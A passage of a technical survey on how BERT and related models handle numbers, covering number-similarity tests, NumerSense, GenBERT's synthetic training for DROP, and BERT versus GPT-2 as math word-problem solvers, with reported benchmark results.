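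BERT does less well with larger numbers and ordinary similarity scores. BERTScore, a common measure, compares two sentences by matching their BERT vectors. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) changed the numbers in financial sentences and checked whether larger changes lowered the score more. When they made random changes to one sentence, BERT's score ranked the closest version above the furthest 92% of the time. When they used changes such as shifting a decimal and compared pairs from different sentences, it ordered the pairs correctly 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. BERTScore itself is partly responsible, because it matches each token with its most similar counterpart, so "4%" can match "40%" closely. A version of BERT trained further on financial text did no better.

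Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested models that turn a whole sentence into one vector. The vector for "Who owns over 15% of the company?" should be closer to the vector for an answer that gives a 20% stake than to the vector for an answer that gives a 5% stake. With encoders, the question's vector was closer to the correct answer's 51% of the time on average, compared with 56% for models built on large decoders. The decoders were much larger, and most of the encoders had received extra training to produce sentence vectors, so the difference cannot be attributed to masked pretraining.

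Low scores here mean that similarity between vectors does not track the numerical condition. The vectors may still contain the numerical information, and training can increase its effect on similarity. Fujimaki and Kato (2026), in *NumColBERT*, improved a BERT-style search model by training it to separate documents that meet a numerical condition from those that do not. None of these four studies includes ModernBERT, a redesigned encoder from late 2024, so they do not settle how well newer encoders represent numbers.

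### Filling in a missing number

Masked models can also answer without a probe. *Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced NumerSense, a set of sentences with the number word hidden, such as "A bird usually has [MASK] legs." The model ranks twelve number words by probability, and its answer is correct if the right word comes first.

The larger BERT model scored 37.6% on the 1,131 original sentences, and the larger RoBERTa model scored 45.9%. After fine-tuning on about 10,500 similar sentences, they scored 50.0% and 54.1%, respectively. People scored 89.7% from memory and 96.3% with access to Wikipedia. GPT-2 scored 29.9%, compared with 32.0% for the smaller BERT model, but Lin and colleagues had to test it differently. They inserted each number word and compared the probabilities of the complete sentences.

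Small changes in wording often changed the prediction. In one sentence about wheels, BERT correctly predicted "four", but it predicted "two" when "round" was added before "wheels". Adding sentences altered with such adjectives to the test set lowered the larger BERT model's score from 37.6% to 27.2%. The lower score includes the original sentences, so accuracy on the altered ones alone was about 21%. The accuracy of people answering from memory fell by only 1.4 points.

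BERT also seems to rely on the noun next to the blank. Lin and colleagues put 1,000 random words into the first blank of "a ... usually has ... legs". On average, BERT gave "four" a probability of 39% in the second blank, more than twice that of "two". The word "legs" alone would explain why BERT answers "four" for birds.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Contextualized Number Prediction*, Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2020) fine-tuned BERT on financial news to predict any value from 1 to $10^{16}$ instead of choosing a word. Their results therefore also reflect training on the task. Their best version first predicts the number's power of ten, then its position within that range. It can assign high probability to both thousands and millions, for example, without favouring the values in between.

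A network with BERT's pretraining predicted the correct power of ten for 74.6% of hidden numbers, compared with 5.5% for a baseline that always guessed the median. The same network without pretraining reached 68.8%, so pretraining helped, but most of the accuracy did not depend on it. The pretrained network's average error was half a power of ten, or roughly a factor of three. Its accuracy fell to 56.9% on dollar amounts, partly because the full set contains many dates, which are easier to predict.

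The model used other numbers in the text. When Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick hid those as well, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 62.2%. But a nearby number can help without any calculation. For example, a price of several million dollars makes another price in the millions more likely.

### Recall, plausibility and calculation

Filling a blank can require recall, estimation or calculation. The number of legs on a bird is a fact that may have appeared in BERT's training text. The number of employees at a company is often impossible to know from one sentence, so a model can only give a plausible value. In the cookie problem, a reader can calculate the answer from the text alone.

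NumerSense mostly tests facts. Its mathematics category, with sentences such as "I will be ten next year, as I am nine now", makes up 7.3% of the set. Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick distinguish their task from word problems because the text usually contains no calculation that determines the hidden number. They score whether a prediction has the right power of ten. On that measure, 19 counts as correct when the answer is 17, but it would be wrong in a word problem. A poor score on either test is therefore weak evidence that BERT could not learn to choose an operation, and a good score would be weak evidence that it could calculate.

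### Typical sizes and scientific notation

Knowing typical sizes can help with a word problem, for instance by showing that 2,600 kilograms is a suspicious answer for a dog's weight. In *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) tested BERT for this knowledge by giving it sentences such as "The dog is heavy" and training a linear probe to predict the animal's weight. Because dogs vary in weight, the probe predicted a distribution over twelve ranges, spaced by order of magnitude. The correct distributions came from numbers that appear with each noun on the web.

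The probe on BERT's vectors chose the most common weight range for 33% of objects. A baseline that predicted the same distribution for every object scored 15%, and Zhang and colleagues estimated a rough upper limit of 54%. For lengths, the probe scored 42%, compared with a baseline of 24% and an estimated limit of 57%. Both scores are about halfway between the baseline and the limit, so by this measure BERT's vectors contained about half of the obtainable information. ELMo did slightly better, with 36% for weights and 43% for lengths.

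NumBERT is a new BERT model pretrained on text with every number in scientific notation, to test the effect of notation. It receives 314.1 as the digits 3141, a special exponent symbol and the exponent 2, so the order of magnitude has its own token. NumBERT predicted the right weight range slightly less often than BERT (32%), but its probability distributions were closer to the correct ones on a measure that penalises near misses less than distant ones. It was also more accurate at comparing the size or weight of two things (76% against BERT's 71%). Word2vec, which gives each word one fixed vector, scored 74% on that test, so the original BERT had no advantage over it there.

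### Giving the model the number's value

Thawani and colleagues asked whether a better representation of numbers also helps a model predict words. Their dataset, Wiki-Convert, contains more than 900,000 Wikipedia sentences in which editors had marked a measurement and its unit, so it excludes numbers that are only labels, such as the 747 in "Boeing 747". They kept BERT's main weights fixed, trained a new layer to predict hidden words, and compared several ways of turning numbers into vectors. The best method divided the number line into 200 ranges on a logarithmic scale and learned one vector for each.

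In one example, ordinary BERT predicted "statue" for both an object weighing 100 pounds and one weighing 10,000 pounds. With the new vectors, it predicted "bomb" for the first and "car" for the second. The average improvement was small, with accuracy rising from 65.6% to 66.2% on Wiki-Convert and from 57.9% to 60.0% on financial comments. Deleting the numbers from Wiki-Convert lowered accuracy only to 63.7%, so most of the hidden words were predictable without them. In text without marked numbers, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 51.7%, a slight gain given the variation between runs.

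xVal goes further and puts the value directly into the vector. Golkar, Pettee and colleagues (2023), in *xVal*, replace every number with the same token and multiply that token's learned vector $u$ by the number's value $x$:

$$h=x\,u$$

In Golkar and colleagues' method, the vectors for 26 and 17 point in the same direction but differ in length. A separate output predicts a missing number as a single value and is trained with squared error, so predicting 18 in place of 17 gives a much smaller loss than predicting 90. They used a network based on GPT-2's design but trained it by masking, because their scientific data had no natural left-to-right order.

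xVal's clearest gain came with values missing from the training data. In simulations of planetary orbits, one measure of orbit size was either 1 or above 1.16 during training, and the test used values in between. xVal's mean squared error was 0.00016, compared with 0.0041 for the best method that wrote numbers as tokens. Most token-based methods predicted only values they had seen for that measure. However, the test values fell within the training range, so this is an easier problem than the one on which Wallace and colleagues' probes failed.

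xVal was less accurate than several token-based methods on orbit sizes like those in training. It also did badly at predicting a planet's mass, which the data left very uncertain. Golkar and colleagues suspect that a single predicted value is unsuitable when several answers are plausible, a situation that Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick's method can represent.

According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), adding xVal to an existing BERT requires replacing the model's input vectors and output layer for numbers, which takes an amount of computation comparable to pretraining. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) proposes a less disruptive design that keeps the ordinary number tokens and places an extra token, computed from the number's value, in front of them. For existing models, *Numeracy in Large Language Models* recommends fine-tuning on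 varied numerical examples as the most practical option.

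## Training BERT to answer arithmetic questions about a passage

Researchers also fine-tuned BERT on numerical examples to answer the questions in DROP, which combine reading with simple arithmetic. Each question comes with a passage of about 200 words, often a summary of an American football game or a historical event, and about 62% of the answers are numbers. To keep the questions difficult, Dua and colleagues tested them on an older reading model as crowd workers wrote them, and accepted only those the model got wrong.

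DROP's main score is a version of F1, which measures the word overlap between a predicted answer and the correct one. A prediction with a wrong number scores zero, even if its other words are right. Dua and colleagues scored 96.4 when they answered a sample of the questions themselves, while the larger BERT model scored 32.7. BERT had only the answer head it uses in ordinary reading tests, which marks a span of the passage. It scored 70.1 when the answer was a single phrase but only 14.8 when it was a number, because many of the numbers do not appear in the passage and have to be calculated.

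### Answer heads for counts and sums

Dua and colleagues built NAQANet, a system with more heads. It used a different encoder, but later systems kept its heads and replaced the encoder with BERT. The span heads give each token one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it. The count head selects a whole number from 0 to 9. The arithmetic head assigns plus, minus or zero to every number in the passage, and an ordinary program adds up the signed numbers. A type head estimates which of the other heads suits the question.

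Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020), in *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, write the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ about a passage $c$ as a sum over the heads $h$:

$$p(a\mid q,c)=\sum_{h}p(h\mid q,c)\,p(a\mid q,c,h)$$

Suppose that, for the cookie problem, the type head gives the arithmetic head a probability of 0.7 and the span head 0.2. If the arithmetic head gives 26 − 9 a probability of 0.6 and the span head gives the "17" in the story a probability of 0.5, the answer 17 has a total probability of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.52. DROP supplies answers without the steps that lead to them, so training increases this total, which rewards the model for subtracting 9 from 26 but also for copying the number of sweet cookies.

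The heads also fix in advance which answers are possible. The count head cannot output 12, and no head can multiply or divide. Allowing longer sums makes training harder, because the software has to search for every expression that gives the correct answer. If a passage contains 20 numbers, there are $3^{20}$ (about 3.5 billion) ways to assign plus, minus or zero to each one. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning*, searched only expressions with up to three numbers, which leaves fewer than 10,000 expressions for such a passage.

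The MTMSN system uses BERT as its encoder. It can extract several phrases for one answer, and it has an additional head that subtracts a number from 100. This head is used for questions such as what percentage of a population was not German, when the passage says that 22.5% were German but never mentions 100.

MTMSN also corrects a weakness in the arithmetic head, which chooses each number's sign separately. The signs can each be reasonable but wrong in combination, as can happen when a model fills several blanks at once. For example, the head might give every number a minus or a zero and produce a large negative answer. MTMSN takes a few of the most probable expressions and rescores each as a whole. Rescoring raised F1 from 71.2 to 72.8 with the smaller BERT model.

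To see how much the heads contribute, Hu and colleagues counted the training questions for which at least one head could produce the correct answer. Span extraction alone covered 56.4% of them, and a model limited to it scored 38.9 F1. Adding the arithmetic head raised coverage to 91.7% and F1 to 59.2. Adding the count head next raised them to 94.4% and 63.6, and then adding subtraction from 100 raised them to 97.9% and 72.8.

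The last of these additions increased coverage by only 3.5 points but F1 by 9.2, probably because many percentages match some sum or difference of other numbers in the passage. Without the right operation, the model would have trained on expressions that gave the correct answer by coincidence.

Other systems with the smaller BERT model scored lower. NABERT, which combines BERT with heads like those of NAQANet, scored 58.8. NABERT+ scored 66.0. Saha, Joty and Hoi (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning*, describe it as a version of NABERT with added standard numbers and expression templates.

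Hu and colleagues examined 100 of MTMSN's errors and classed 38 as incorrect arithmetic. In one passage, Northern Cyprus has 256,644 inhabitants, 2,482 of them born in the UK, and the question is how many were born elsewhere. MTMSN answered 144,923 instead of 254,162. A program does the subtraction, so MTMSN must have chosen the wrong numbers or signs.

Another difficulty with leaving the calculation to a program is that the span head cannot use the result, because the addition takes place outside the network. Geva and colleagues illustrate this with a football player. If the question is how many yards Phil Dawson threw for touchdowns in total, the program can add the numbers and return the sum. But if the question is who threw 45 yards in total, the model needs the sum to choose a name.

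### GenBERT: a decoder built from BERT's weights

Geva and colleagues replaced the count and arithmetic heads with a decoder that writes numbers digit by digit, so their model, GenBERT, can in principle write any number. GenBERT keeps one span head for the passage and one for the question, and its type head chooses between these two and the decoder. The mixture formula still applies, with the decoder's probability for an answer given by the chain rule, as in any left-to-right model.

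GenBERT's encoder starts with the weights of the smaller BERT model. The decoder shares those weights, so training changes both together. BERT has no weights for a decoder's attention to an encoder, so GenBERT reuses BERT's ordinary attention weights there. To let the encoder and decoder behave differently, Geva and colleagues added a small separate layer on top of each and gave the output its own start and end symbols. The decoder begins with what BERT learned from masked text, but BERT was not trained to generate text from left to right.

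GenBERT splits every number into single digits, so 1996 becomes four tokens. Geva and colleagues did this because Wallace and colleagues' results suggested that a model can compute a number's value more easily from its digits than from subword pieces.

Geva and colleagues also changed how the model receives positions. BERT has a separate vector for each of 512 positions, and an expression such as 1086.1 − 2.54 + 343.8 occupies only the first few. A model trained on short expressions might learn to calculate only with numbers at the start of a text. To prevent this, they shifted the positions of each short example by a random amount, as if other text came before it.

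This model scored 49.3 when fine-tuned on DROP without any other numerical training. That was better than BERT with only a span head but well below the systems with arithmetic heads.

### The synthetic training data

Geva and colleagues generated two datasets. The first contains a million training examples without a story. Its six templates cover sums and differences of up to four numbers, averages, largest and smallest values, dates and percentages. One example is 517.4 − 17484 − 10071.75 + 1013.21, and another is to find the largest of 13.42, 115.5 and 72.76. The training and validation examples used different whole numbers, so the model could not succeed by memorising particular values.

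The second dataset contains 2.5 million questions about short passages. It follows a method that Hosseini and others published in 2014, which treats a word problem as a record of who has how many of what, and each verb as a change to that record. Geva and colleagues extracted the 12 most common sentence patterns from Hosseini's word problems. A program fills these patterns with words about history or American football, drawn from a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words, and combines three to six of them into a passage. It tends to reuse words from earlier sentences so that the passage stays about the same people and things. The questions come from 13 other templates, and the program can calculate the answers because it tracks every quantity.

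In one generated passage, a commander recruits 1949 Polish families in Spain and a householder recruits 1996 Japanese families there. There are also 77 Chinese families and 10,913 white rebels in Spain, and several other groups in Russia. One question is "How many more Japanese families were in Spain than Polish families?", and the answer is 1996 − 1949 = 47. Another question is how many of the families in Spain were not Polish. To answer it, the model has to add 1996 and 77 to get 2073, and leave out the rebels because they are not families.

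Training only on such material could erase some of what BERT had learned about language. Geva and colleagues therefore kept masked language modelling in the mix, using 700,000 stretches of Wikipedia text from pages on subjects such as wars, sports seasons and populations. The combined loss is

$$L=L_{\text{answer}}(\text{arithmetic})+L_{\text{answer}}(\text{passages})+\lambda\,L_{\text{masked}}$$

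where λ sets the weight of the masked loss. They trained GenBERT on the arithmetic first and then on both datasets together. It answered more than 96% of the synthetic validation questions correctly.

GenBERT learned to solve the arithmetic examples with digit tokens, but an otherwise identical version with BERT's ordinary subword tokens did not. Unlike the comparison between BERT and ELMo, this one isolates the effect of the tokens, at least for learning to calculate.

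### Results on DROP and SQuAD

Geva and colleagues fine-tuned each version of GenBERT on DROP and compared it with NABERT+ and MTMSN. All the models in this table use the smaller BERT, and the figures are F1 scores on DROP's development set.

| Model | All questions | Numbers | Single phrases | Lists of phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBERT, no synthetic data | 49.3 | 42.3 | 67.3 | 21.1 |
| GenBERT, arithmetic only | 68.2 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 24.2 |
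| GenBERT, passages only | 67.8 | 69.2 | 72.6 | 22.0 |
| GenBERT, both | 72.3 | 75.2 | 74.5 | 24.2 |
| NABERT+ | 66.0 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 22.4 |
| MTMSN | 72.8 | 75.0 | 71.3 | 53.4 |

The synthetic data raised GenBERT's score by 23 points, mostly through questions with numerical answers. Either dataset alone gave a gain of more than 18 points, so much of their benefit must overlap. GenBERT scored half a point below MTMSN, which did far better on questions whose answers are lists of phrases because it has a procedure for extracting them. GenBERT did better when the answer was a single phrase. Geva and colleagues suggest that some of those questions require a calculation before the model can choose the phrase, as in the example of who threw 45 yards.

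Two of the training precautions had smaller effects on DROP. Removing the masked loss from the arithmetic-only version lowered its score from 68.2 to 67.2, and removing the random shifts as well lowered it to 65.4.

The masked loss made more difference to ordinary reading. On SQuAD, where every answer is a phrase from the passage, the original BERT scored 88.6. After arithmetic training, GenBERT's encoder scored 85.8 without the masked loss and 88.1 with it. The encoder trained on both datasets matched the original at 88.6, so numerical training did not have to harm reading, provided that BERT's original task continued alongside it.

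GenBERT's encoder was also useful without the decoder. When Geva and colleagues used its weights in place of BERT's in NABERT+, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 63.0% to 65.1%. The same change raised the share from 67.3% to 69.3% in MS-TAG, a system for extracting several phrases. These gains are much smaller than GenBERT's own. In NABERT+, a program does the addition and subtraction, so the model benefits less from being able to calculate.

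GenBERT's mistakes after the full training reflect the contents of the synthetic data. In a sample of 100 errors, 43 involved questions that were not numerical or required skills that the data did not cover, such as sorting. Another 23 were near misses, including numbers with only some of the correct digits, such as 110100 instead of 1130100. A system that uses a program for the calculation would not drop a digit this way.

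A high score on DROP doesn't prove that a model has followed the question. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, shuffled all the words in DROP's numerical questions, and MTMSN with the larger BERT still scored about 50, down from 78.0. The shuffled questions kept the same names and numbers, though, so a person could often have guessed their meaning too.

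In a stricter test, Al-Negheimish and colleagues took questions that compare two things and replaced their passages with unrelated ones. GenBERT still correctly answered 57% of the questions it had previously got right, not much more than it would by guessing between the two things. For NAQANet the figure was 98%, so it had hardly been using the passages for these questions.

### Word problems and the resemblance of the training data

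Geva and colleagues also tested the models on the addition and subtraction problems in three sets of word problems from MAWPS. The models had been trained on DROP but not on these problems. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Model | AddSub | SOP | SEQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBERT, no synthetic data | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| GenBERT, arithmetic only | 22.8 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| GenBERT, passages only | 10.4 | 21.5 | 12.1 |
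| GenBERT, both | 22.8 | 28.3 | 22.3 |
| NABERT+ | 19.2 | 19.6 | 17.4 |
| MTMSN | 32.2 | 28.0 | 32.5 |

Training on synthetic data raised GenBERT's share of correct answers from almost none to about a quarter. The training transferred to a new kind of text, but GenBERT still scored far below the best solver that Patel and colleagues trained on MAWPS itself. MTMSN, whose arithmetic head suits problems of this kind, did better than GenBERT on two of the three sets.

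All the models failed completely when the calculation had more than three terms. This is unsurprising for MTMSN, since the search for its training expressions stopped at three numbers. GenBERT's failure is more informative because its arithmetic examples included expressions with four numbers. It did well on that dataset as a whole but still could not solve stories that required calculations of that length.

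Kim, Hong and colleagues (2021) found in *Have You Seen That Number?* that leading DROP models also failed when passages contained numbers outside the range of their training data, including larger ones.

Saha and colleagues argue that even GenBERT's successes overstate how well it generalises. Like many of DROP's passages, its synthetic passages are about history and American football, and they use similar vocabulary, the same operations and numbers of similar length. When Saha and colleagues plotted vectors for the synthetic questions and DROP's questions, the two groups overlapped. The researchers object to the word-problem results for the same reason, because the synthetic passages follow Hosseini's scheme of owners, objects and verbs. The connection is especially close for AddSub, which comes from the same 2014 publication as the sentence patterns.

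This resemblance probably doesn't explain most of GenBERT's improvement, because the passages helped less than the bare arithmetic on all three sets of word problems. On AddSub, GenBERT scored 10.4% with the passages alone and 22.8% with the arithmetic alone, and adding the passages to the arithmetic brought no further gain.

The results on DROP are similar. Arithmetic training without the masked loss used no passages, and it accounted for about 18 of the 23 points that GenBERT gained. The criticism still applies to the choice of operations, because Geva and colleagues selected them with DROP in mind, and many of the remaining errors required skills outside that selection.

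An experiment with another model strengthens the objection. In *NT5?!*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used the same synthetic data to train the smallest version of T5, Google's encoder-decoder. They introduced the datasets in stages, with DROP questions mixed in. The arithmetic examples raised the score from 44.6 to 50.3, and the passages then raised it to 64.4. Most of this model's gain came from the passages, which resembled DROP, although they may also have helped it apply the arithmetic it had just been trained on.

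### Restricting attention and ordering digits by size

In BERT's vocabulary, the tokens most similar to "50" include "1950s". If a passage describes one person as in his 80s and another as in her 90s, a model may treat these as decades of birth and answer that the first person is older. To address this, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Numerical-Contextual Knowledge to Improve Numerical Reasoning in Question Answering*, tried to improve how GenBERT represents numbers by limiting what numbers can attend to.

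NC-BERT adds a layer on top of GenBERT's encoder. In this layer, a digit can attend only to the names and things in its own sentence and to the words immediately around it. The decoder can attend only to numbers and to the question.

Kim and colleagues were concerned that this would weaken the information about size in the digits' vectors, so they added a loss term from DICE. The name stands for "Deterministic, Independent-of-Corpus Embeddings". Sundararaman, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Methods for numeracy-preserving word embeddings*, designed it to give numbers vectors whose similarity follows their distance on the number line. In NC-BERT, a program picks two digits $a$ and $b$ at random from the input and compares their encoder vectors $v_a$ and $v_b$:

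$$L_{\text{num}}=\left\lVert\,\frac{2\,|a-b|}{|a|+|b|}-d_{\cos}(v_a,v_b)\right\rVert_2$$

The cosine distance $d_{\cos}$ is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors. For the digits 4 and 5, the target distance is 2 × 1/9, or about 0.22. For 2 and 6 it is 1, and for 0 and 9 it is 2. The term measures relative difference, so it pushes 1 and 2 further apart (0.67) than 8 and 9 (0.12). It also compares individual digits, so it treats the 9 in 900 and the 9 in 19 alike.

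The restricted layer raised GenBERT's F1 on DROP from 72.30 to 72.65, and adding the DICE term raised it to 73.55. The DICE term alone gave 72.38. Kim and colleagues conclude that limiting attention dilutes the information about size and that DICE restores it. The scores fit that explanation but are weak evidence for it, because Kim and colleagues list only one random seed, and a difference of less than a point could easily be due to chance.

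NC-BERT also writes its answers with the last digit first, which raised the score only from 73.55 to 73.59. Reversing the digits had made a large difference to small decoders trained on addition from random weights, but GenBERT had already been trained on a million examples in the normal order.

In another test, Kim and colleagues restricted attention in every layer of the existing encoder, without adding a new one, and the score fell from 72.3 to 40.8. BERT had learned its weights with unrestricted attention, and fine-tuning did not make up for losing it. The drop is evidence of how much this trained encoder depends on attention between numbers and the wider text, but not of how well an encoder would do if it were trained with the restriction from the start.

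### Why the decoder was not enough

After fine-tuning on DROP but before numerical training, GenBERT scored 49.3 overall and 42.3 on questions with numerical answers. It already had a decoder that could produce any number. The larger BERT, which had only a span head, had scored 14.8 on the numerical questions, so the decoder probably helped. But the same GenBERT architecture reached 75.2 on them after numerical training, so most of the remaining difficulty lay in learning which number to produce.

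Saha and colleagues give examples of errors by a GenBERT that they trained without synthetic data. When asked by how many percentage points the male share of a population (50.2%) exceeded the female share (49.8%), the model answered 3.2 instead of 0.4. For the difference between 10.7 and 0.9, it answered 1.7 instead of 9.8. Both wrong answers are properly formed numbers of a plausible size.

Their own system uses BERT to read the passage, selects an operation and its numbers, and leaves the calculation to a program. Using only DROP's answers as its training signal, it answered 51.0% of the numerical questions correctly, compared with 42.3% for GenBERT without synthetic data. Handing over the calculation helped, but the system still had to learn which numbers and operations to select. This was hard because each question allowed about 12,000 possible choices on average, and a wrong choice could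 give the right answer by coincidence.

The need for numerical training was not limited to decoders made from BERT's weights. T5, unlike BERT, was pretrained to generate text, but its smallest version still scored only 31.8 on numerical answers after fine-tuning on DROP alone. Yang and colleagues raised this to 70.4 by also training it on the synthetic data, SQuAD and a task of recognising question types. Their T5 had 60 million parameters, compared with 110 million in GenBERT's encoder.

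Some pretrained text-generating models learn more from DROP itself. The next larger T5 started 11 points higher in Yang and colleagues' tests. In *Reflection of Thought* (2022), BART, an encoder-decoder pretrained to restore corrupted text, scored 70.6 after fine-tuning on DROP, and a version of T5 scored 64.6. BART came close to GenBERT's final score without training on the synthetic data.

BART and T5 made many calculation errors. *Reflection of Thought* describes a method that substitutes other numbers into a problem and uses the model's answers to work out the expression behind them. The method raised BART's score on numerical answers from 66.3 to 75.2 and T5's from 55.5 to 69.8, but barely changed their scores on single-phrase answers.

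## BERT and GPT-2 compared as word-problem solvers

From 2017 to about 2022, most neural solvers wrote an equation for a word problem and left the calculation to an ordinary program. *Deep Neural Solver for Math Word Problems* (Wang, Liu and Shi, 2017) introduced this approach with a recurrent network, an older design that processes text one word at a time. Developers later replaced parts of that network with BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2, so both masked encoders and left-to-right decoders were used for the same task.

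### From a story to an equation

Once the software has replaced the numbers with placeholders, the solver chooses from a small set of symbols: the placeholders, the operators and a few constants. It needs the constants because some equations use numbers that are not in the problem. In an example from *Foundation of Intelligence* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. The equation is 12 ÷ 60 × 50, but 60 does not appear in the text.

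An equation can also be written as a tree. *Non-Autoregressive Math Word Problem Solver with Unified Tree Structure* (Bin, Han and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem in which Dana earns $13 an hour, works 10 hours on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, and spends $40. If n1 to n4 stand for these numbers in order, she has n1 × (n2 + n3) − n4 dollars left. The tree has the minus sign at the top. Its right branch is n4, and its left branch multiplies n1 by the sum of n2 and n3. A program calculates from the bottom up: 10 + 3 = 13, then 13 × 13 = 169, then 169 − 40 = 129.

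A sequence decoder writes the equation one symbol at a time, often in an order that needs no brackets, such as n1 n2 n3 + × n4 −. It can produce strings that are not valid equations, so early solvers used extra rules to block invalid symbols.

A tree decoder starts at the top instead. In GTS, the best-known design, each position in the tree has a vector for the quantity that the decoder still has to express. At the top, that quantity is the money Dana has left. The decoder chooses the minus sign and derives one vector for what she earned and another for what she spent. A branch ends when the decoder chooses a number, so the result is always a valid equation. Like a sequence decoder, GTS takes its earlier choices into account when making each new one.

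### The MWPToolkit comparison

Lan and colleagues compared 17 solvers on six datasets, mostly using five-fold cross-validation. BERTGen and RoBERTaGen pair their encoders with a Transformer decoder, while GPT-2 uses a single causal network to process the problem and write the equation.

Three of the datasets are new here: ASDiv-A, with about 1,200 English arithmetic problems; Draw1K, with 1,000 English algebra problems; and HMWP, with 5,491 Chinese ones. Some problems in Draw1K and HMWP need more than one equation, and the software joins these equations with a special symbol. The figures are answer accuracy in percent, and the last two solvers have no pretraining.

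| Solver | Math23K | MAWPS | ASDiv-A | SVAMP | Draw1K | HMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTGen | 76.6 | 86.9 | 71.5 | 24.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| RoBERTaGen | 76.9 | 88.4 | 72.1 | 30.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| GPT-2 | 74.3 | 75.9 | 61.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 | 49.0 |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 61.5 | 85.6 | 59.3 | 20.7 | 28.3 | 32.4 |
| Graph2Tree | 75.3 | 85.6 | 75.3 | 35.0 | 41.0 | 45.1 |

BERTGen beat GPT-2 on four of the six datasets, by margins from 2.3 points on Math23K to 11.0 on MAWPS. On SVAMP, BERTGen was slightly behind GPT-2, while RoBERTaGen was 4.6 points ahead. GPT-2 scored highest of all 17 solvers on HMWP.

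GPT-2 trailed both encoders on Draw1K, where three quarters of the problems have more than one equation, compared with only about a third in HMWP. This makes it hard to explain the HMWP result by saying that a decoder is better at writing several equations. Language does not explain the result either, because Math23K is also Chinese and GPT-2 came behind there.

On Math23K, BERTGen scored 15.1 points higher than the Transformer without pretraining, and GPT-2 scored 12.8 points higher, so the two pretrained models differed by only 2.3 points. Both kinds of pretraining seem to have helped a great deal, although the pretrained models may also have been larger.

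On MAWPS, the Transformer without pretraining scored within 1.3 points of BERTGen and almost ten points above GPT-2, so masked pretraining can hardly explain BERTGen's lead over GPT-2 on that dataset.

BERTGen's lead on MAWPS also depends on the scoring method. Lan and colleagues measured equation accuracy too, which requires an exact match with the reference equation. BERTGen scored 79.0% on this measure and GPT-2 scored 75.4%, so the lead falls from 11.0 points to 3.6. Most of the lead in answer accuracy therefore came from equations that gave the right value but differed from the reference. This may be partly because the toolkit prepares the data differently for different models.

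### What differs besides the direction of attention

BERTGen and GPT-2 differ in almost everything that could affect the result. BERT learned from books and Wikipedia by predicting masked words, while GPT-2 learned from web pages by predicting the next word. BERTGen also adds a decoder to BERT, which gives it extra parameters and a separate component for writing equations. The GPT-2 that won on HMWP, a Chinese dataset, was presumably not the one that lost on MAWPS, because the Chinese datasets require models with Chinese pretraining.

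It is unclear whether BERTGen's decoder started with pretrained weights. Lan and colleagues list it only as a Transformer, but Jie, Li and Lu (2022), in *Learning to Reason Deductively*, describe BERTGen and RoBERTaGen as using the pretrained model for both encoder and decoder. If the decoder did start with BERT's weights, as GenBERT's did, masked pretraining contributed to writing solutions as well as reading problems. Separating these effects requires encoders and decoders trained on the same data, which other researchers built later.

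Graph2Tree's results are a further reason not to attribute the scores to pretraining alone. It had the highest score on SVAMP, 35.0%, and beat both pretrained encoders on ASDiv-A, Draw1K and HMWP. Its encoder combines a recurrent network with two graphs. One connects each number to the words that describe it, such as "12" to "earns" and "hour". The other connects larger numbers to smaller ones, which provides information about size that a solver given only placeholders lacks. This information helps because people more often subtract a smaller number from a larger one.

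Patel and colleagues fed RoBERTa's vectors into Graph2Tree, which raised its score on SVAMP from 36.5% to 43.8%. The same vectors raised a plain recurrent solver's score from 24.2% to 40.3%. Masked pretraining clearly helped these solvers, but Patel and colleagues did not test GPT-2's vectors in the same way.

With RoBERTa's vectors, the plain recurrent solver scored ten points more on SVAMP than RoBERTaGen did in Lan and colleagues' test. The two systems share a pretrained encoder, so the difference must come from the other components or from the training. The ten-point gap is more than twice RoBERTaGen's lead over GPT-2.

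### Solving problems without the question

If encoders score well because they understand the problem better, their scores should fall sharply when part of the problem is missing. Patel and colleagues' removed-question test, which they ran on MAWPS, ASDiv-A and SVAMP, provides evidence on this. The table compares the accuracy of the best solver, Graph2Tree with RoBERTa's vectors, with that of a program that always gives the most common equation template.

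| Dataset | With the question | Without the question | Most common template |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 88.7 | 77.7 | 17.7 |
| ASDiv-A | 82.2 | 64.4 | 21.2 |
| SVAMP | 43.8 | 30.8 | 11.7 |

The stories must contain strong hints about the equation, because guessing the most common template does far worse. Patel and colleagues found some of these hints by examining the attention weights of a solver that had no information about word order and usually attended to a single word. For a story in which John delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses, the solver put all its weight on "every" and correctly predicted 3 × 8. When they changed the problem to give a total of 24 letters and ask for the number of houses, the solver still attended to "every" and predicted 3 × 24.

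The stronger solvers still made some use of the question. Patel and colleagues divided the problems in ASDiv-A by whether Graph2Tree could solve them without the question. With the question included, Graph2Tree solved 92.8% of the problems it had already solved and 63.3% of those it had failed. The question therefore made a difference in many cases, but a solver could score well on the older datasets without using it much.

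That weakens the case that the encoders understand the problems better. Even the solver without word order scored two points higher on MAWPS than GPT-2 did in Lan and colleagues' test, which used a slightly different version of the data. GPT-2 is sensitive to word order, so its low score is probably a poor measure of how well it understood the stories, and the same caution applies to the encoders' high scores.

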